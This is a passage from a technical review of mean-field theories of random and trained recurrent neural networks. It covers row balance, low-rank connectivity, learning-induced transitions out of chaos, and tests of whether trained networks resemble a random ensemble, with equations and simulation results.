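$$\bar x=\frac1N\sum_i\xi_i x_i,\qquad \frac{d\bar x}{dt}\approx-\bar x+\frac{J_1}{\sqrt N}\sum_j\nu_j\tanh(x_j).$$

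The sum over j has N nearly independent terms and grows like √N, so the coherent activity stays about the same size as the network grows. Landau and Sompolinsky chose ξ and ν to be orthogonal, so the sum of ξ_i ν_i is zero and the coherent activity doesn't feed back through the structured part that produced it. If the vectors overlapped, the activity would reinforce itself and drive the network to a fixed point.

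When J₁ is much smaller than g, mean-field theory still works. The coherent activity follows the independent fluctuations passively, and its autocorrelation is (J₁/g)² times that of a single unit. At J₁ = 1, g = 2 and N = 4,000, the coherent activity was about 0.4 times a typical unit's total activity. Without the structure, the ratio would be about 0.016.

As J₁ approaches g, the networks begin to differ from one draw to the next. Landau and Sompolinsky measured the variance of the coherent activity over time in 300 draws at each of several sizes. As N grew, the spread of this variance across draws leveled off at a nonzero value instead of shrinking. (Their text places the effect at J₁ near g, but the plot's caption gives J₁ = 0.2 and g = 2.) When J₁ exceeded g, a substantial fraction of draws settled into fixed points or limit cycles instead of remaining chaotic.

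The cause is a feedback loop through the random weights. Although the structured part ignores the coherent activity, the random weights do not. They turn it into an extra input to each unit, proportional to the sum of J_ij ξ_j over j. This input has a pattern that depends on the draw, and the pattern generally overlaps with ν. The structured part then picks it up and returns it to the coherent activity. A rough estimate of the strength of this loop, before the flattening of tanh weakens it, is

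$$\frac{J_1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i,j}\nu_i\,J_{ij}\,\xi_j=J_1\,g\,z,$$

where z is one Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. The double sum has N² terms, each with a variance of about g²/N, so it grows like √N and cancels the factor 1/√N in front. The loop is therefore as strong in a network of a million units as in one of a thousand, and its strength and sign depend on the draw. If z is positive, the coherent activity reinforces itself, which favors a fixed point. If z is negative, the activity opposes itself after a delay, which favors oscillation.

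### Row balance

Landau and Sompolinsky removed the loop by correcting the random weights. The corrected weights are

$$\tilde J_{ij}=J_{ij}-\frac{\xi_j}{N}\sum_k J_{ik}\,\xi_k.$$

For every unit i, the sum of the corrected weights times ξ_j is now exactly zero, so the random part no longer transmits coherent output, and z is zero in every draw. The correction to any one weight is about 1/√N of the weight's typical size, or 1/63 at N = 4,000.

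With row balance, the differences between draws shrank as N grew. Landau and Sompolinsky say this suggests self-averaging, at least for the values of J₁ they tested, but doesn't prove it. They also compared the same random matrix with and without row balance at J₁ = 2.5. The original network went to a fixed point, while the row-balanced one was chaotic. Nearly all row-balanced draws stayed chaotic as J₁ increased.

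At large J₁ the row-balanced networks behave in a new way. With J₁ = 15.8, g = 2 and N = 4,000, the coherent activity stays near one of two opposite values for a while and then switches abruptly to the other. To see why, write each unit's activity as ξ_i x̄ plus a small deviation δx_i. The deviations approximately obey

$$\frac{d\,\delta x_i}{dt}=-\delta x_i+s\sum_jJ_{ij}\,\delta x_j,\qquad s=1-\tanh^2(\bar x).$$

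The slope s acts as an adjustable gain. When x̄ is near zero, s is near 1 and the deviations grow, so their sum along ν pushes x̄ away from zero. When x̄ is large, s is small and the deviations die out, so x̄ falls back. Growth and decay balance where sg = 1, which for g = 2 means x̄ = ±0.88. The deviations change very slowly there, so the network lingers near these values. Landau and Sompolinsky found that as they varied g, the most frequent size of x̄ closely followed the value given by sg = 1.

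This regime requires row balance and either an odd output function or equal values for all the ξ_i. Landau and Sompolinsky doubt that a biologically plausible learning rule could tune a network this precisely. With more than two structured pairs of vectors, even a generalized row balance did not preserve the chaos.

### Predicting one network from its leading eigenvalue

The small deviations are a sum of patterns, one for each eigenvector of the row-balanced random matrix. While x̄ is near its critical value, nearly all these patterns decay. The one that persists belongs to the leading eigenvalue, λ₁, which has the largest real part. That real part is close to g in every large draw, but λ₁ can be either real or one of a complex pair. In 100 draws with N = 8,000, Landau and Sompolinsky found 37 with a real λ₁ and 63 with a complex one.

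At large J₁, many networks with a real leading eigenvalue spent more time near one of the two coherent values than near the other. As J₁ increased, this imbalance grew until the networks stopped switching and settled at a fixed point. Most networks with a complex leading eigenvalue instead developed a rhythm while still chaotic, and eventually settled into a limit cycle.

The leading eigenvalue also predicts the period of this rhythm. The amplitude c of the leading pattern obeys

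$$\frac{dc}{dt}=(-1+s\,\lambda_1)\,c.$$

If the activity repeats, c must have the same size after one full cycle, so s must average 1/Re λ₁ over the cycle. The phase of c advances at a rate of s Im λ₁, which then averages Im λ₁/Re λ₁. A full turn therefore takes

$$T=2\pi\,\frac{\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda_1}{\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_1}.$$

This derivation assumes an exact cycle, but the formula also works for most networks that are still chaotic. Landau and Sompolinsky tested it on 181 such networks. The average period was 231 time units and the median prediction error was under 8, although the formula failed for a notable minority. The periods had a standard deviation of 212, so the ensemble average would have been a poor guess for most individual networks. The predicted period depends on the particular network's weights, but only through a single number calculated from them.

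Five years earlier, *Synchronization in random balanced networks* (García del Molino, Pakdaman and colleagues, 2013) had reported the same division in networks without chaos. In their main example, half of the units excite and half inhibit on average, and the random part of each unit's incoming weights sums to zero. They replaced the whole network with a few equations for the average activity and the leading pattern. These equations have two stable fixed points just above the onset of activity if the pattern's eigenvalue is real, and a limit cycle if it is complex. In both cases, the equations closely matched simulations of the full network.

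García del Molino and colleagues also compared networks with and without the structured part. Row balance makes the eigenvalues of the two weight matrices identical, yet the network without the structured part was irregular and the one with it settled into regular collective activity. Eigenvalues alone therefore can't predict the dynamics. Using the period formula requires already knowing that the network has a strong structured part and row balance.

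They concluded that the activity of such networks remains random at large N, because it depends on extreme eigenvalues and not on averages over all of them. The later simulations support this only in part. Landau and Sompolinsky found that the share of draws with a real leading eigenvalue levels off at roughly three in ten for N above about 8,000, so larger networks do not all become alike in this respect. (The periods should lengthen with N, because the imaginary part of λ₁ shrinks. García del Molino and colleagues state that they shorten, which contradicts their own formula for the frequency.)

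But the structure strength J₁ needed to end the chaos also grows with N, at least as fast as √N. In networks of 16,000 units, most draws were still chaotic at J₁ around 100. Landau and Sompolinsky conjecture that at infinite N, almost every row-balanced network is chaotic for any fixed J₁. They leave open how fast J₁ must grow with N for the leading eigenvalue to keep visibly affecting the chaos. If J₁ is fixed, that effect could disappear as N grows. The draw-to-draw differences without row balance are more likely to persist, because the strength of the feedback loop does not depend on N.

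### The same eigenvalues, different dynamics

Row balance also matters in networks with no structured part, provided that the output function is not odd. Takasu, Gast and Kennedy (2026), in *Local connectivity balance shapes population dynamics in random recurrent networks*, studied weights of the form

$$J_{ij}-\frac{\mu}{N}\sum_kJ_{ik},$$

where μ runs from 0 (no balance) to 1 (complete balance, with each unit's incoming weights adding up to zero). They call this local connectivity balance. In the limit of large N it changes neither the distribution of the individual weights nor the spectrum of eigenvalues, and they prove that no eigenvalue leaves the disk of radius g. Someone who compared a balanced network with the original ensemble by these two standards would find no difference.

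The dynamics can differ greatly all the same. Write φ for the output function, ⟨φ⟩ for the average output of all units, and v_i for the sum of the original weights J_ik into unit i. The input to unit i is then

$$\sum_jJ_{ij}\big(\varphi(x_j)-\langle\varphi\rangle\big)+(1-\mu)\,\langle\varphi\rangle\,v_i.$$

The last term is an input that the network generates for itself, and row balance removes it. For an odd function such as tanh, the average output of a large random network is zero, so there is nothing to remove. Accordingly, the Lyapunov exponent did not change with μ in Takasu and colleagues' simulations of tanh networks. Landau and Sompolinsky's networks also use tanh, but their structured part keeps the coherent activity away from zero, so row balance has an effect.

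When the output function is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1, the average output is positive, and the self-generated input pushes many units onto the flat parts of the curve, where they respond little to one another, which suppresses chaos. Takasu and colleagues derive that chaos begins when g²⟨φ′(x)²⟩ exceeds 1 at the fixed point. For the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the critical gain is 4 with complete balance and about 10 with none. At a gain of 7, a balanced network would therefore be chaotic, while an unbalanced one with the same eigenvalue spectrum would be at a fixed point. In simulations of 1,000 units at g = 10, the Lyapunov exponent rose steadily with μ.

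Balance has the opposite effect on units whose output is zero for negative x and equal to x otherwise. In networks of these units, higher activity raises the average output, which raises the self-generated input and drives runaway growth. Activity diverged once the gain passed about 1.4 without balance, but remained stable up to about 1.8 with complete balance.

Large balanced networks resemble one another, so the quantities involved are still self-averaging. Takasu and colleagues recovered accurate predictions by averaging over balanced weights from the start. In the equation for the covariance of a unit's input, this multiplies the squared average output by (1−μ)² and changes nothing else. The original theory fails for these networks because it averages over the wrong ensemble, so simulating larger networks would not help. Adding up each unit's incoming weights reveals the problem, because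 these sums have a standard deviation of g in the original ensemble but are all zero under complete balance.

### When the starting state matters too

In some networks, the weights do not determine the long-term averages either. In *Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks*, Martorell, Calvo and colleagues (2025) gave the weights of the 1988 model a positive mean, which they varied while keeping g = 4 (in the notation used here). With a mean weight of 2.4/N, the network is chaotic and each unit's activity averages to zero over time. At 6.4/N, the network settles at a fixed point. At 4.8/N, it is chaotic, but the average activity of the population, M, is not zero.

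A positive mean weight also adds a structured part to the connectivity, but this part is smaller than Landau and Sompolinsky's by a factor of √N. Its feedback through the random weights shrinks like 1/√N, so mean-field theory still holds for averages over units.

When M is not zero, each unit has its own constant input, as in networks with non-negative rates, and its activity fluctuates around its own long-term average. Physicists call this ergodicity breaking, because averaging one unit's activity over a long time no longer gives the ensemble average. The theory predicts how widely the units' long-term averages spread, and Martorell and colleagues confirmed the prediction in 100 draws of 2,000 units. The theory can't predict which units have high averages, because that depends on the draw.

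The starting state determines the sign of these averages. Because tanh is odd, reversing the sign of every x_i in a solution gives another solution. When M is not zero, the network therefore has two mirror-image chaotic states. Two copies of the network with the same weights but different starting states can give unit 17 long-term averages of +0.5 and −0.5. A finite network occasionally jumps between the two states, so its averages would return to zero over an extremely long time. The typical wait for a jump grows with N.

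Martorell and colleagues also found that the largest Lyapunov exponent and the number of dimensions varied substantially across 50 draws of a 2,000-unit network in this chaotic state. They attribute the variation to ergodicity breaking, but the choice between mirror-image states can't be the reason, because reversing all the signs leaves both quantities unchanged. They tested only one network size, so the variation could also be a finite-size effect. Repeating the measurement at several sizes, as Landau and Sompolinsky did for coherent activity, would show whether the variation shrinks as networks grow.

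## Statistical theories of networks changed by learning

A learning rule changes a network's weights according to the network's activity and its errors on a task. The new weights depend on the task, on one another and on the random initial weights, so a theory can no longer average over each weight separately. Most mean-field theories of trained networks therefore divide the weights into a part built from a few vectors learned for the task and a part that remains random and matters only through its variance.

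### How training makes weights dependent

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of its units' activities, and training strengthens the output weight of any unit that is active when the output is too low. After training, the output weights are correlated with the activity, so the N terms of the sum add up to about N times the size of one term, compared with √N times for terms of random sign. Learned weights can therefore be √N times smaller than random ones and still have as much effect.

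In a network with N = 1000 and g = 2, a typical random weight is about 0.06 in size, but learned weights of about 0.001 can produce an input of order one. Adding the learned weights to the random ones changes the variance of the weights by about one part in 4,000, so a histogram of the weights would look the same before and after training.

Some training methods change the distribution of a network's weights, but that change is not necessarily what makes the trained network work. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) reports a consistent change in the distribution of recurrent weights in networks trained to produce stable, well-timed activity. Shuffling one trained network's weights among its existing connections made it lose its stability, even though the weight distribution and wiring diagram stayed the same. A theory based only on the weight distribution would predict the same behavior before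 and after the shuffle.

### A random part plus a pair of vectors

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks in which the weight from unit j to unit i is

$$J_{ij}+\frac{m_i n_j}{N}.$$

J_ij is random with variance g²/N, as before. The second term is built from one pair of vectors, m and n, and has rank one because each of its columns is a multiple of m. Several training methods produce exactly this form. In echo-state networks and FORCE learning, a readout unit forms a weighted sum of the activities and sends it back to the network through fixed weights. The readout weights correspond to n and the feedback weights to m.

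The theory assumes that m and n are independent of the random weights and that their entries are of order one, so each structured weight is of order 1/N. Landau and Sompolinsky's structured weights were √N times larger, so chance overlaps with the random weights made their networks differ from draw to draw. In this theory, those overlaps vanish as N grows.

The total input to unit i is

$$\sum_jJ_{ij}\tanh(x_j)+\kappa\,m_i,\qquad \kappa=\frac1N\sum_jn_j\tanh(x_j).$$

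κ measures how strongly the activity overlaps with n. The structured part of the weights computes κ and returns it to every unit, multiplied by that unit's entry in m. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter because it summarizes the collective state of the network.

At a fixed point, x_i equals its input. Averaged over draws of the random weights, it has mean κm_i and variance g²⟨tanh²(x)⟩. To find κ, suppose that the pairs (m_i, n_i) come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, that m has variance 1, and that the covariance of m and n is s. Then n_i and x_i are jointly Gaussian across units, and their covariance is sκ. For such a pair, integration by parts gives ⟨n tanh(x)⟩ = ⟨n x⟩⟨φ′(x)⟩, where φ′ is again the slope of tanh. The result is

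$$\kappa=s\,\langle\varphi'(x)\rangle\,\kappa,\qquad \Delta(0)=g^2\langle\tanh^2(x)\rangle+\kappa^2,$$

where Δ(0) is the variance of x across all units.

One solution is κ = 0. Any other requires ⟨φ′(x)⟩ = 1/s, which is possible only if s is greater than 1, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. In that case, feedback amplifies a small overlap with n, and the growing activity pushes units onto the flatter parts of tanh until the average slope has fallen to 1/s. −κ is also a solution, and the starting state determines which of the two the network reaches.

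The average slope depends only on Δ(0), so s alone determines the total variance of the activity. And because tanh²(x) = 1 − φ′(x), the second equation becomes

$$\kappa^2=\Delta(0)-g^2\Big(1-\frac1s\Big).$$

Random weights therefore reduce κ by contributing part of Δ(0), which stays the same as g increases. With s = 2, Δ(0) is about 1.79, and κ falls from 1.34 without random weights to 1.13 at g = 1 and 0.65 at g = 1.65.

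### Rest, structured activity and two kinds of chaos

A fixed point of this network becomes unstable to random disturbances when g²⟨φ′(x)²⟩ exceeds 1. For s = 2, this happens at a gain of about 1.65. With the random weights alone, the network would be chaotic at any gain above 1, so the structure suppresses chaos by keeping many units partly saturated.

At gains just above 1.65, the activity fluctuates chaotically, but each unit still has its own long-term average, κm_i plus a constant contribution from the random weights. The equation for κ is the same as before, so the total variance stays at 1.79 while the share due to κ continues to shrink, reaching zero at a gain of about 1.95. Above that gain, the activity is the same as in the purely random network.

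| Regime | κ | Gain if s is below 1 | Gain if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | below 1 | never stable |
| Structured fixed points | not 0, either sign | absent | below 1.65 |
| Structured chaos | not 0, either sign | absent | 1.65 to 1.95 |
| Unstructured chaos | 0 | above 1 | above 1.95 |

The eigenvalues of the weight matrix give the same conditions for the stability of rest. The random weights' eigenvalues fill a disk of radius g, and the structured part adds a single outlier at s. Rest is unstable in one direction, close to m, if the outlier exceeds 1, and in many directions if the disk extends past 1.

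An external input I_i changes the average activity of unit i to κm_i + I_i. When m and n are orthogonal, κ is 0 without input, and only an input that overlaps with n makes κ nonzero and so produces a response along m. In a simulated network of 3,500 units, individual units responded to a step input in many different ways, but the two main directions of the population's activity lay in the plane of m and I, as the theory predicts.

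Each additional pair of vectors adds one overlap. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used the theory to choose vectors for four tasks without any training. Two pairs were enough for the hardest task, which was to accumulate noisy evidence about one of two features of a stimulus while a context signal indicated which feature mattered.

### Structure that depends on the random weights

These designed networks satisfy the independence assumption, but trained ones generally do not. Training adjusts n for a particular draw of the random weights, and Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic note that the result is correlated with that draw and may be strong compared with it. They nevertheless mention unpublished work in which their theory gave a good description of networks trained to produce a constant output.

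Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, credit Rivkind and Barak (2017) with showing that the dependence between the feedback loop and the initial weights can be essential. Rivkind and Barak analyzed a network trained to have several fixed points and found that it would not work without this dependence. The form of the correlation, and how it produced the fixed points, remained unclear.

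To describe the correlation, Schuessler and colleagues use the overlaps

$$\theta_k=\frac1N\,\mathbf n^{T}\mathbf J^{k}\,\mathbf m,\qquad k=0,1,2,\dots$$

The overlap θₖ is found by multiplying the vector m by the random weight matrix **J** k times and comparing the result with n. The first overlap, θ₀, is the covariance s introduced earlier. If m and n are independent of **J**, all the other overlaps vanish as N grows.

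These overlaps determine the outlying eigenvalues. An eigenvector **v** with eigenvalue λ satisfies (λ**I** − **J**)**v** = **m**(**n**ᵀ**v**)/N. Solving for **v** and multiplying by **n**ᵀ/N leaves an equation for λ alone, and for an outlier one can expand it as

$$\lambda=\theta_0+\frac{\theta_1}{\lambda}+\frac{\theta_2}{\lambda^2}+\dots$$

For independent vectors this gives λ = s, the single outlier above. If θ₁ is also nonzero, the equation is quadratic, so one pair of vectors can produce two outliers, which would otherwise require two pairs.

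Suppose g = 0.8, θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1.44. The eigenvalues of the random part alone stay within 0.8 of zero, and the structured part alone has only zero eigenvalues. Their sum has outliers at 1.2 and −1.2, so the resting state is unstable. Choosing n = 2.25 **J**m produces such a network. Keeping m and n but drawing new random weights would reduce θ₁ to nearly zero, and the network would return to rest. With θ₀ = 2.4 and θ₁ = −2, the outliers are a complex pair, 1.2 ± 0.75i, and small disturbances grow while oscillating with a period of about 8.4.

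(Correlation does not always add outliers. If each overlap is b times the one before, the series sums to a single outlier at θ₀ + b.)

The nonzero fixed points follow from the same series. Substituting the fixed-point equation x = **J** tanh(x) + κm into the definition of κ over and over, with the Gaussian identity used at each step, gives

$$\frac{1}{\langle\varphi'\rangle}=\theta_0+\theta_1\langle\varphi'\rangle+\theta_2\langle\varphi'\rangle^2+\dots,$$

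which is the eigenvalue equation with λ = 1/⟨φ′⟩. Each real outlier above 1 therefore comes with a pair of fixed points, provided that the random weights leave some variance for κ. Schuessler and colleagues found that the outliers also determine whether these fixed points are stable.

The structured part has to grow quickly as outliers are added, with its size roughly proportional to the product of the ratios |λ|/g, one for each outlier. In an example with N = 1,000, g = 0.8 and outliers at 1.5, 1.75, 2 and so on, the estimated size of the structured part exceeds that of the whole random matrix once there are five outliers. A larger g reduces the size needed, because the random weights then contribute more to producing the outliers.

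Training only n also limits which fixed points the network can have. If g is below 1 and the feedback κ is replaced with a constant, each value of the constant gives exactly one fixed point. These fixed points form a curve that depends only on m and the random weights, and every fixed point that any n could produce lies on it. For g up to 0.5, pairs of points on this curve had a correlation of at least 90% in absolute value. Schuessler and colleagues suggest that this could explain why such networks forget one learned pattern when they learn the next.

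When gradient descent adjusts all the recurrent weights instead of a feedback loop, the total change can still have low rank, and the trained network still depends on correlations between that change and the initial weights. One can average the overlaps θ_k across draws only if one knows how n depends on **J**. For an actual trained network, one has to measure the overlaps or derive them from the learning rule.

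### Following the network during training

Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derives the course of training from the learning rule itself. The network starts in the chaotic state and has to produce a constant output y*. Its output is y = Σ w_i tanh(x_i), which returns to the units through fixed random feedback weights. The recurrent weights never change. Only the readout weights learn, according to

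$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,(y^*-y)\tanh(x_i).$$

When the output is too low, the rule raises the weights of units with positive activity and lowers those of units with negative activity. The learning rate α is 0.007, so learning takes about 140 units of time, while the chaotic fluctuations decorrelate within 20 to 30. The target is √N, so the feedback to each unit is of order one at the end of training. In the notation above, training has to bring κ = y/√N from 0 to 1.

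Integrating the learning rule shows that the readout weights are a record of past activity, with each moment weighted by the error at that time. The output therefore depends on how closely the present activity resembles the past:

$$\kappa(t)=\alpha\int_0^t\big(1-\kappa(s)\big)\,C(t,s)\,ds.$$

C(t,s) is the autocorrelation of the units' outputs between times s and t. It now depends on both times because the network changes as it learns. At first C decays quickly, so only the last 20 to 30 time units contribute and κ is about 0.03. But even this weak feedback gives every unit a nearly constant input, which keeps C from decaying to zero. Older learning then starts to contribute too, so κ grows and C decays even less.

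Since κ changes slowly, one can treat it as constant while solving for the fast fluctuations. The closed equation for the autocorrelation becomes

$$\Delta(\tau)-\frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2}=g^2C(\tau)+\kappa^2.$$

For the particle that represents the autocorrelation, κ² is a constant extra force. As it increases, the valley through which the particle rolls becomes shallower and finally disappears, and the chaotic fluctuations disappear with it. This happens when

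$$g^2\langle\varphi'(x)^2\rangle=1\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta(0)=g^2\langle\tanh^2(x)\rangle+\kappa^2.$$

For g = 1.3 the solution is κ ≈ 0.2, so chaos ends when the output has reached only a fifth of its target. This critical feedback strength depends on g but not on the learning rate. The critical time at which training reaches it depends on both. Vaidya calculates this time by solving the equation for κ(t) numerically, treating the fast decay of C and the slow change of its long-delay value separately.

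Vaidya compared the theory with 33 simulated networks of 5,000 units at g = 1.3. In each run, the fluctuations of the output died out at about κ = 0.2, after which the output rose smoothly. The delay before the output started to rise at all varied between runs, and the theory, which gives a single trajectory, does not predict this delay. Vaidya therefore shifted each run in time so that all reached κ = 0.8 together. After the shift, the average output and autocorrelation matched the theory closely.

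Because of this alignment, the comparison tests the shape of the learning curve and the output level at which chaos ends. It doesn't test the prediction of how long a given network must train before it becomes stable. Vaidya attributes the varying delays to the finite size of the networks, which is plausible, but the simulations used only one size. They also used only one gain and a constant target, which is about the simplest output a network can learn.

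### Learning in the recurrent weights

Vaidya leaves learning in the recurrent weights themselves to future work. In the 2026 preprint *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues address it for networks that have finished training. They point out that ordinary training yields one of a vast number of solutions that would perform the same task. To explore the others, they introduce a parameter that controls how much learning reshapes the recurrent weights. At one extreme these weights stay random, and at the other they develop a structure suited to the task.

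Clark and colleagues' mean-field theory covers the whole range of restructuring. In nonlinear networks, more restructuring causes a transition from chaotic, high-dimensional activity to ordered, low-dimensional activity, and the ordered networks continue to perform the task beyond the period they were trained on. Clark and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce the muscle activity of macaques during reaching movements and compared the networks with simultaneous recordings from motor cortex. The networks that best matched the recordings had relatively little restructuring and kept a large random part.

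Other theories start from a learning rule in which each weight depends only on the activity of the two units it connects. In the Hopfield model of memory, the weight between units i and j is proportional to the sum of ξ_i ξ_j over all stored patterns ξ. The number of patterns can be a fixed fraction of N, in which case the weight matrix no longer has low rank. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (Clark, 2026) gives a mean-field theory for this model and for versions with interactions among more than two units.

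The few patterns that the network is recalling each have an overlap with the activity that is of order one, like κ. Every other pattern has an overlap of about 1/√N, but there are so many of them that together they produce an input of order one. Treating this input as independent noise gives the wrong equations, because a unit's output slightly changes these small overlaps, which then feed back to the unit, as happens with correlated reciprocal weights. Clark accounts for this feedback with the cavity method, adding either a unit or a pattern.

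In the classic version with two-state units, stable memories vanish abruptly once the number of patterns exceeds about 0.14N. Clark finds that a network with continuous activity can still retrieve a pattern accurately for a while even when it stores too many patterns to have stable memories, because the activity slows down near where those memories used to be. A theory of fixed points alone would not describe this temporary retrieval.

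In these models the patterns are in place before the network runs. *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics* (Clark and Abbott, 2024) instead lets the weights change continuously with the activity while decaying back toward fixed random values, and applies dynamic mean-field theory to units and weights together. Theorists studying gradient descent often begin with linear networks. Bordelon, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) show that a low-dimensional system of equations describes how a linear network with small initial weights learns to integrate white noise.

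### What these theories retain of one network

The low-rank theory retains some information about individual units. Given m_17 and κ, it predicts that unit 17's activity, averaged over draws of the random weights, is κm_17. With s = 2 and g = 1, such predictions account for 72% of the variance between units at a fixed point. At g = 1.65, where chaos begins, they account for only 24%. The rest of the variance depends on the particular random weights, which the theory describes only by their variance, g²/N.

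Computing κ requires even less information. κ depends on m and n only through their joint distribution, so it stays the same when the pairs (m_i, n_i) are shuffled among units. It also stays the same when new pairs are drawn from that distribution, which makes resampling tests possible. Two networks trained separately on the same task could thus have the same κ even if no unit in one corresponds to any unit in the other.

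If there is correlation with the random weights, one must also know the overlaps θ_k. These depend on the particular matrix **J** only through how it acts on m and n, so a million random weights enter the theory as one variance and a few overlaps.

In Clark and colleagues' theory, population activity becomes deterministic as the network grows, while the responses of single units become independent samples from one distribution. This distribution is Gaussian for random recurrent weights, but when learning restructures the weights, its shape depends on the task. The theory therefore predicts how common each kind of response will be in a large trained network, but not which units will have it.

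## Tests of whether a trained network is typical of an ensemble

Training produces one set of weights, which need not resemble a random draw from any distribution a theorist can write down. Mean-field theories of trained networks assume such a distribution, so researchers have to test the assumption on trained networks. They can redraw the weights from the assumed distribution and check whether the new network still performs the task, or train many networks and compare them.

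### Redrawing the weights of recurrent networks

The shuffling experiment of 2012 was a crude resampling test. It preserved the trained network's wiring and its histogram of weights, but the shuffled network was no longer stable. A better test has to preserve more properties of the trained network than these two.

In a network of rank R, each unit has 2R numbers (its entries in the R pairs of vectors), plus one for each input and output. A trained network of N units can therefore be described as N points, one for each unit, in a space of a few dimensions. The test is to fit a distribution to these points, draw N new points from it, build a network from them and run that network on the task.

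In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2021) found that the dynamics a low-rank network can produce depend on how its connectivity parameters are distributed across neurons. If the distribution is a single Gaussian, which they call a single population, the possible dynamics are strongly restricted. With a mixture of enough Gaussians, a network of rank R can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system.

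A year later, the same five researchers applied the resampling test to networks trained on five tasks from neuroscience. A single Gaussian was enough for three of the tasks: judging a noisy stimulus, comparing two stimuli across a delay, and combining evidence from two senses. Two populations were needed for the other two tasks, which were judging whichever of two noisy signals a context cue indicates and reporting whether two stimuli separated by a delay match.

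The low-rank theory suggests why the context task is harder. Call the two signals u_A and u_B. For a network with one pair of vectors and one Gaussian population, the integration by parts used earlier gives, for slowly varying signals,

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt}=-\kappa+\langle\varphi'(x)\rangle\,\big(s\kappa+s_Au_A+s_Bu_B\big),$$

where s_A and s_B are the covariances of n with the two input vectors. The cue can lower the average slope ⟨φ′(x)⟩ by pushing units onto the flat parts of tanh, but the slope multiplies both signals, so their relative influence is the same in both contexts. With two populations there are two average slopes. Suppose signal A acts on κ only through population 1 and signal B only through population 2. A cue that lowers the slope of population 2 from 0.8 to 0.1 then cuts the influence of B to an eighth and leaves that of A alone. The researchers found this kind of gain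 control in their trained networks.

Adding more pairs of vectors did not remove the need for a second population. Single-population networks of higher rank still fell short on the context task, even after the researchers retrained the fitted distribution itself. (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic had designed a network without separate populations for a similar task, so one population may be able to do it in some form.)

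A resampling test means little if the fitted distribution is too flexible. With one narrow Gaussian per unit, the resampled network would be a copy of the original. One network trained on the matching task had 4,096 units, each described by seven numbers, for a total of 28,672. The fitted distribution divided the units into populations of 3,050 and 1,046, and needed only 57 numbers, not counting the means, to specify two covariance matrices and the share of units in each population. But for this task the researchers had to retrain the fitted distribution before the resampled networks performed well, so the fit alone had missed something.

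A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a network can fail even if its task needs only one population. The researchers also trained 100 networks of 512 units on each task without restricting their rank. They separated the learned change from the initial random weights, kept its largest components, and resampled those. This worked better when the initial weights had a variance of 0.1/N than when it was 1/N. Strong initial weights become correlated with the learned change, as in Schuessler and colleagues' theory, and resampling destroys that correlation along with any population structure.

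The number of populations depends on the training settings as well as the task. With different settings, one network solved the context task with three populations and left a fourth unused. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* compares trained and resampled networks on another context task, using a model of the auditory cortex that again predicts a non-random population structure.

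### Redrawing the weights of image networks

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, ran a similar test on networks that classify images. These networks have no loops, and each layer passes its output to the next. The model treats the incoming weights of each unit in a layer as an independent draw from one Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix **C**, so that the layer's weight matrix is

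$$\mathbf W=\mathbf G\,\mathbf C^{1/2}.$$

The entries of **G** are independent standard Gaussian numbers. If the model is right, everything the layer has learned is in **C**, and **G** can be replaced with new random numbers.

One can't redraw the layers separately, though. After a redraw of layer 1, its unit 17 responds to different features of an image, so the covariance matrix of layer 2 no longer fits, because it refers to the old units. But the similarity between a layer's responses to two images is an average over units, like the autocorrelation of a recurrent network, and is nearly the same in every draw of a wide layer. Two sets of responses with the same similarities differ only by a rotation. Guth and colleagues therefore found the rotation **A** that best maps the new responses onto the old ones, drew the next layer with covariance **A**ᵀ**CA**, and repeated this for each later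 layer.

The test used networks with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the largest width, the trained network classified 92% of new images correctly. A network with all its weights redrawn, using covariances from a single trained network, reached 85%, and retraining only its final layer raised this to 89%. The gap between trained and redrawn networks was larger in narrower networks.

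These accuracies need a baseline, because random features can also classify images fairly well. Guth and colleagues report that most such methods without learned features stay below 83%, but they cite one that reached 90%. The 85% therefore isn't strong evidence that the covariances capture everything the network learned. Other measurements support the model more directly. In smaller networks with three hidden layers, about 30 of the 128 directions in one layer's weights accounted for nearly all the accuracy. Training mostly stretched the initial random cloud of weights along a few directions, and each unit roughly kept its initial position along them. That would explain why the weights still look Gaussian after the learned covariance is removed.

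The agreement is approximate, and Guth and colleagues say that the trained weights are statistically distinguishable from Gaussian ones. After they divided out the covariance, between 2% and 8% of the eigenvalues in the layers they examined lay outside the range for a random matrix, with the smallest share in the early layers.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the Gaussian model was inadequate at the widths people use in practice. Some units in networks trained on ImageNet respond to recognizable objects or textures, which a single Gaussian population would not produce. The success on CIFAR-10 also depended on an unusual design in which the network learns only how to combine the outputs of fixed filters that scan the image. Guth and colleagues suggest trying mixtures of Gaussians next, as in the recurrent networks with several populations.

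### Training many networks on one task

Instead of redrawing weights, one can repeat the training. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They combined four architectures, two output functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units, and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. This made 96 configurations, each of which they trained from 30 random seeds. (A seed fixes the random numbers used in training, including the initial weights.)

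In one task, the network had to remember the last nonzero signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The three memories have eight possible combinations, and a representative network had eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the activity from one memory to another. If the three memories were fully independent, each would have two stable states and an unstable one in between, giving 27 fixed points: the cube's eight corners, the midpoints of its 12 edges, the centers of its six faces, and its center.

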